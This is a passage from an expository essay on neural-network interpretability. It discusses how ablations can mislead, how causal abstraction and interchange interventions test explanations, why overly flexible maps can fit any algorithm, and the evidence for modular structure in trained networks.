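The same example shows why a small effect after an ablation doesn't prove that a part is unimportant. Either frequency alone gives the correct answer the highest score, so removing one leaves every answer correct, at least without noise. Removing both makes all the scores equal. If we removed each frequency separately and measured only accuracy, neither would seem to matter, although together they produce all the differences between the scores.

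Later layers can also actively compensate when earlier components are disabled. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". It found attention heads, small units inside the layers, that copied the name Mary to the output. When the researchers disabled those heads, other heads that had contributed little took over part of their role.

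Suppose part A adds 1.0 to the score of the correct name, while a later part B adds 0.2 when A is active and 0.9 when it isn't. Disabling A lowers the score by only 0.3, from 1.2 to 0.9. The drop is small because A strongly affects B, so it isn't evidence that A has weak links to the rest of the network. If B is held at its usual 0.2 while A is disabled, the score falls by 1.0, which is A's full direct contribution. To measure coupling, researchers therefore have to record changes in other parts as well as in the final output.

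### How many numbers a block needs

The third step in the argument is that one variable per block is enough. In the networks that judged motion or colour, Saha and colleagues found a single direction in the space of activities that predicted the strength of the motion signal fairly well, accounting for 77 per cent of its variance. Another direction did the same for colour. But removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a per cent. To disrupt one judgement without the other, they had to remove a subspace of about 15 dimensions out of 256. Motion accuracy then fell by about 39 per cent, while colour accuracy fell by less than 4.

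So a network doesn't necessarily rely on a number just because that number predicts a quantity. Removing the single direction may have had little effect because other directions carried the same information, just as one frequency can stand in for another. In that case, one number might still be enough to describe the block. But if the 15 dimensions carry different information, a description with one number per block would leave out something that affects the answer. The ablations don't distinguish between these possibilities.

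Allowing a variable to contain many numbers doesn't solve the problem. A variable that records the whole state of a block always predicts what the block will do, but it simplifies nothing. Using such a variable is informative only if it is much smaller than the state it replaces.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any description

The last step is to connect the blocks to the high-level descriptions that researchers find. Researchers often test these descriptions using causal abstraction, in which an intervention on the network should have the same result as the corresponding intervention on the description. They run the network on one input, replace the activity that supposedly represents a variable with the activity from a second input, and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy.

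Someone first has to decide which activity in the network represents the high-level variable. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activities and assigns the variable to some of the rotated dimensions. The search adjusts only the rotation, not the network or the high-level description, to make their outputs agree. This finds variables spread over many neurons, but the rotation is selected because it makes the description work.

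*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that any network can match any algorithm if there is no limit on the map between activities and variables and some fairly weak conditions hold. One condition is that different inputs produce different activities in the hidden layers. A flexible map can then use these differences to calculate whatever variable the algorithm requires, even if the network doesn't calculate it at that point.

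For example, suppose one layer only copies two bits, a and b, and the next layer outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Someone claims that the copying layer already compares the bits. A nonlinear map can relabel that layer's four states using two new variables, "whether the bits differ" and b. Setting the first variable to "equal" and mapping back to the original bits makes a match b, so the next layer outputs 0, as the claim predicts. Every such intervention succeeds, but the map made the comparison, not the copying layer.

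The experiments by Sutter and colleagues had similar results. On the task with John and Mary, nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy for untrained language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to trained models that were too small to solve the task. High accuracy under interventions therefore isn't evidence for a description unless the map is restricted.

Most researchers restrict the map to linear functions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this partly because no large pretrained language model was known to use a nonlinear representation for a causal variable, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences clearly had nonlinear representations. The restriction could still keep researchers from finding correct descriptions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026)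 also limits how much its linear maps can amplify activities, so that they can't make a weak signal look like a variable.

Linear maps can go wrong too. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), they can join features that have no causal connection into a combination that behaves like the variable someone was looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone failed to recover meaningful representations in harder tasks, but more flexible linear maps made false pathways more likely.

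Perfect agreement between two models also does not show where each variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes agreement under interventions from a constructive abstraction, which assigns each high-level variable to a separate group of low-level ones. Near-decomposability would help with this assignment. Researchers could choose the groups from the links alone, before deciding on a high-level description, and allow each high-level variable to depend on only one group. In the copying layer, a and b have no links to each other, so this rule would reject the false claim that the layer compares them. The rule works only if the network has weakly linked groups, and researchers must fix their choice of neurons or directions beforehand.

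### Evidence for and against the explanation

The best argument for weak links is that they tend to appear when a network learns something, especially if the problem has separate parts. Filan and colleagues found that training alone wasn't enough to produce clusters in networks given random images with random labels. When there were too many images to memorise, the pruned networks were no easier to divide than their shuffled versions. With only 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorised them all, and the share of weight leaving an average cluster was 3.4 percentage points lower than after shuffling.

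Another experiment used networks trained on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version the two digits were always the same, and in the other they were chosen independently and the network had to add them. Adding requires recognising both digits, so processing the two halves separately would be useful. In pruned networks trained to add, the share of weight leaving a cluster was 6 points below the shuffled figure, compared with only 1 point below for matching digits. When pictures of clothes were used instead, the two gaps were almost the same, at 3.4 and 2.9 points.

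These results, along with the modules for different axes of movement and the separate subspaces for unrelated tasks, support a limited version of the explanation. If a task has nearly independent parts and training rewards sparse or short links, a network may develop blocks that match those parts. The description is then clear because people already recognise the parts of the task that the blocks correspond to. Sutter and colleagues' results partly fit this, since the maps needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as the language models were trained. But a simpler map could also mean that the network computes the variable more directly, without any weak links.

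One argument against this explanation is that the effects are small. Clustering is only a few percentage points above chance, and most of the weight still leaves the average cluster, so the networks are far from time-scale separation. The clustering also isn't universal. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, five of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were harder to divide than all of their shuffled versions. When Filan and colleagues mixed two kinds of image in one dataset, the networks were no easier to divide than those trained on either kind alone, though one would expect them to be if each kind had its own block.

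A network can also have a clear description without being divided into weakly linked blocks. Soligo and colleagues trained a network to play Pong with the same penalty on long links. It developed only one sparse module, but it had so few links that they could see it relied heavily on the position of its opponent's paddle. This was a flaw, because the opponent always followed the ball and a different opponent might not. When the researchers removed that input and retrained the network, it played almost as well.

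The addition network is harder to explain by weak links, because its most informative variable depends on a strong interaction between both inputs. Irrelevant detail explains this case better and may explain many others, since every layer responds to some combinations of activity and not to others. But this explanation is less complete than Simon and Ando's theorem, which derives the aggregate variables from the links and predicts when those variables will be enough. Although irrelevance explains why a description works once someone has found the right variables, it gives no general reason to expect that the variables will be few or understandable.
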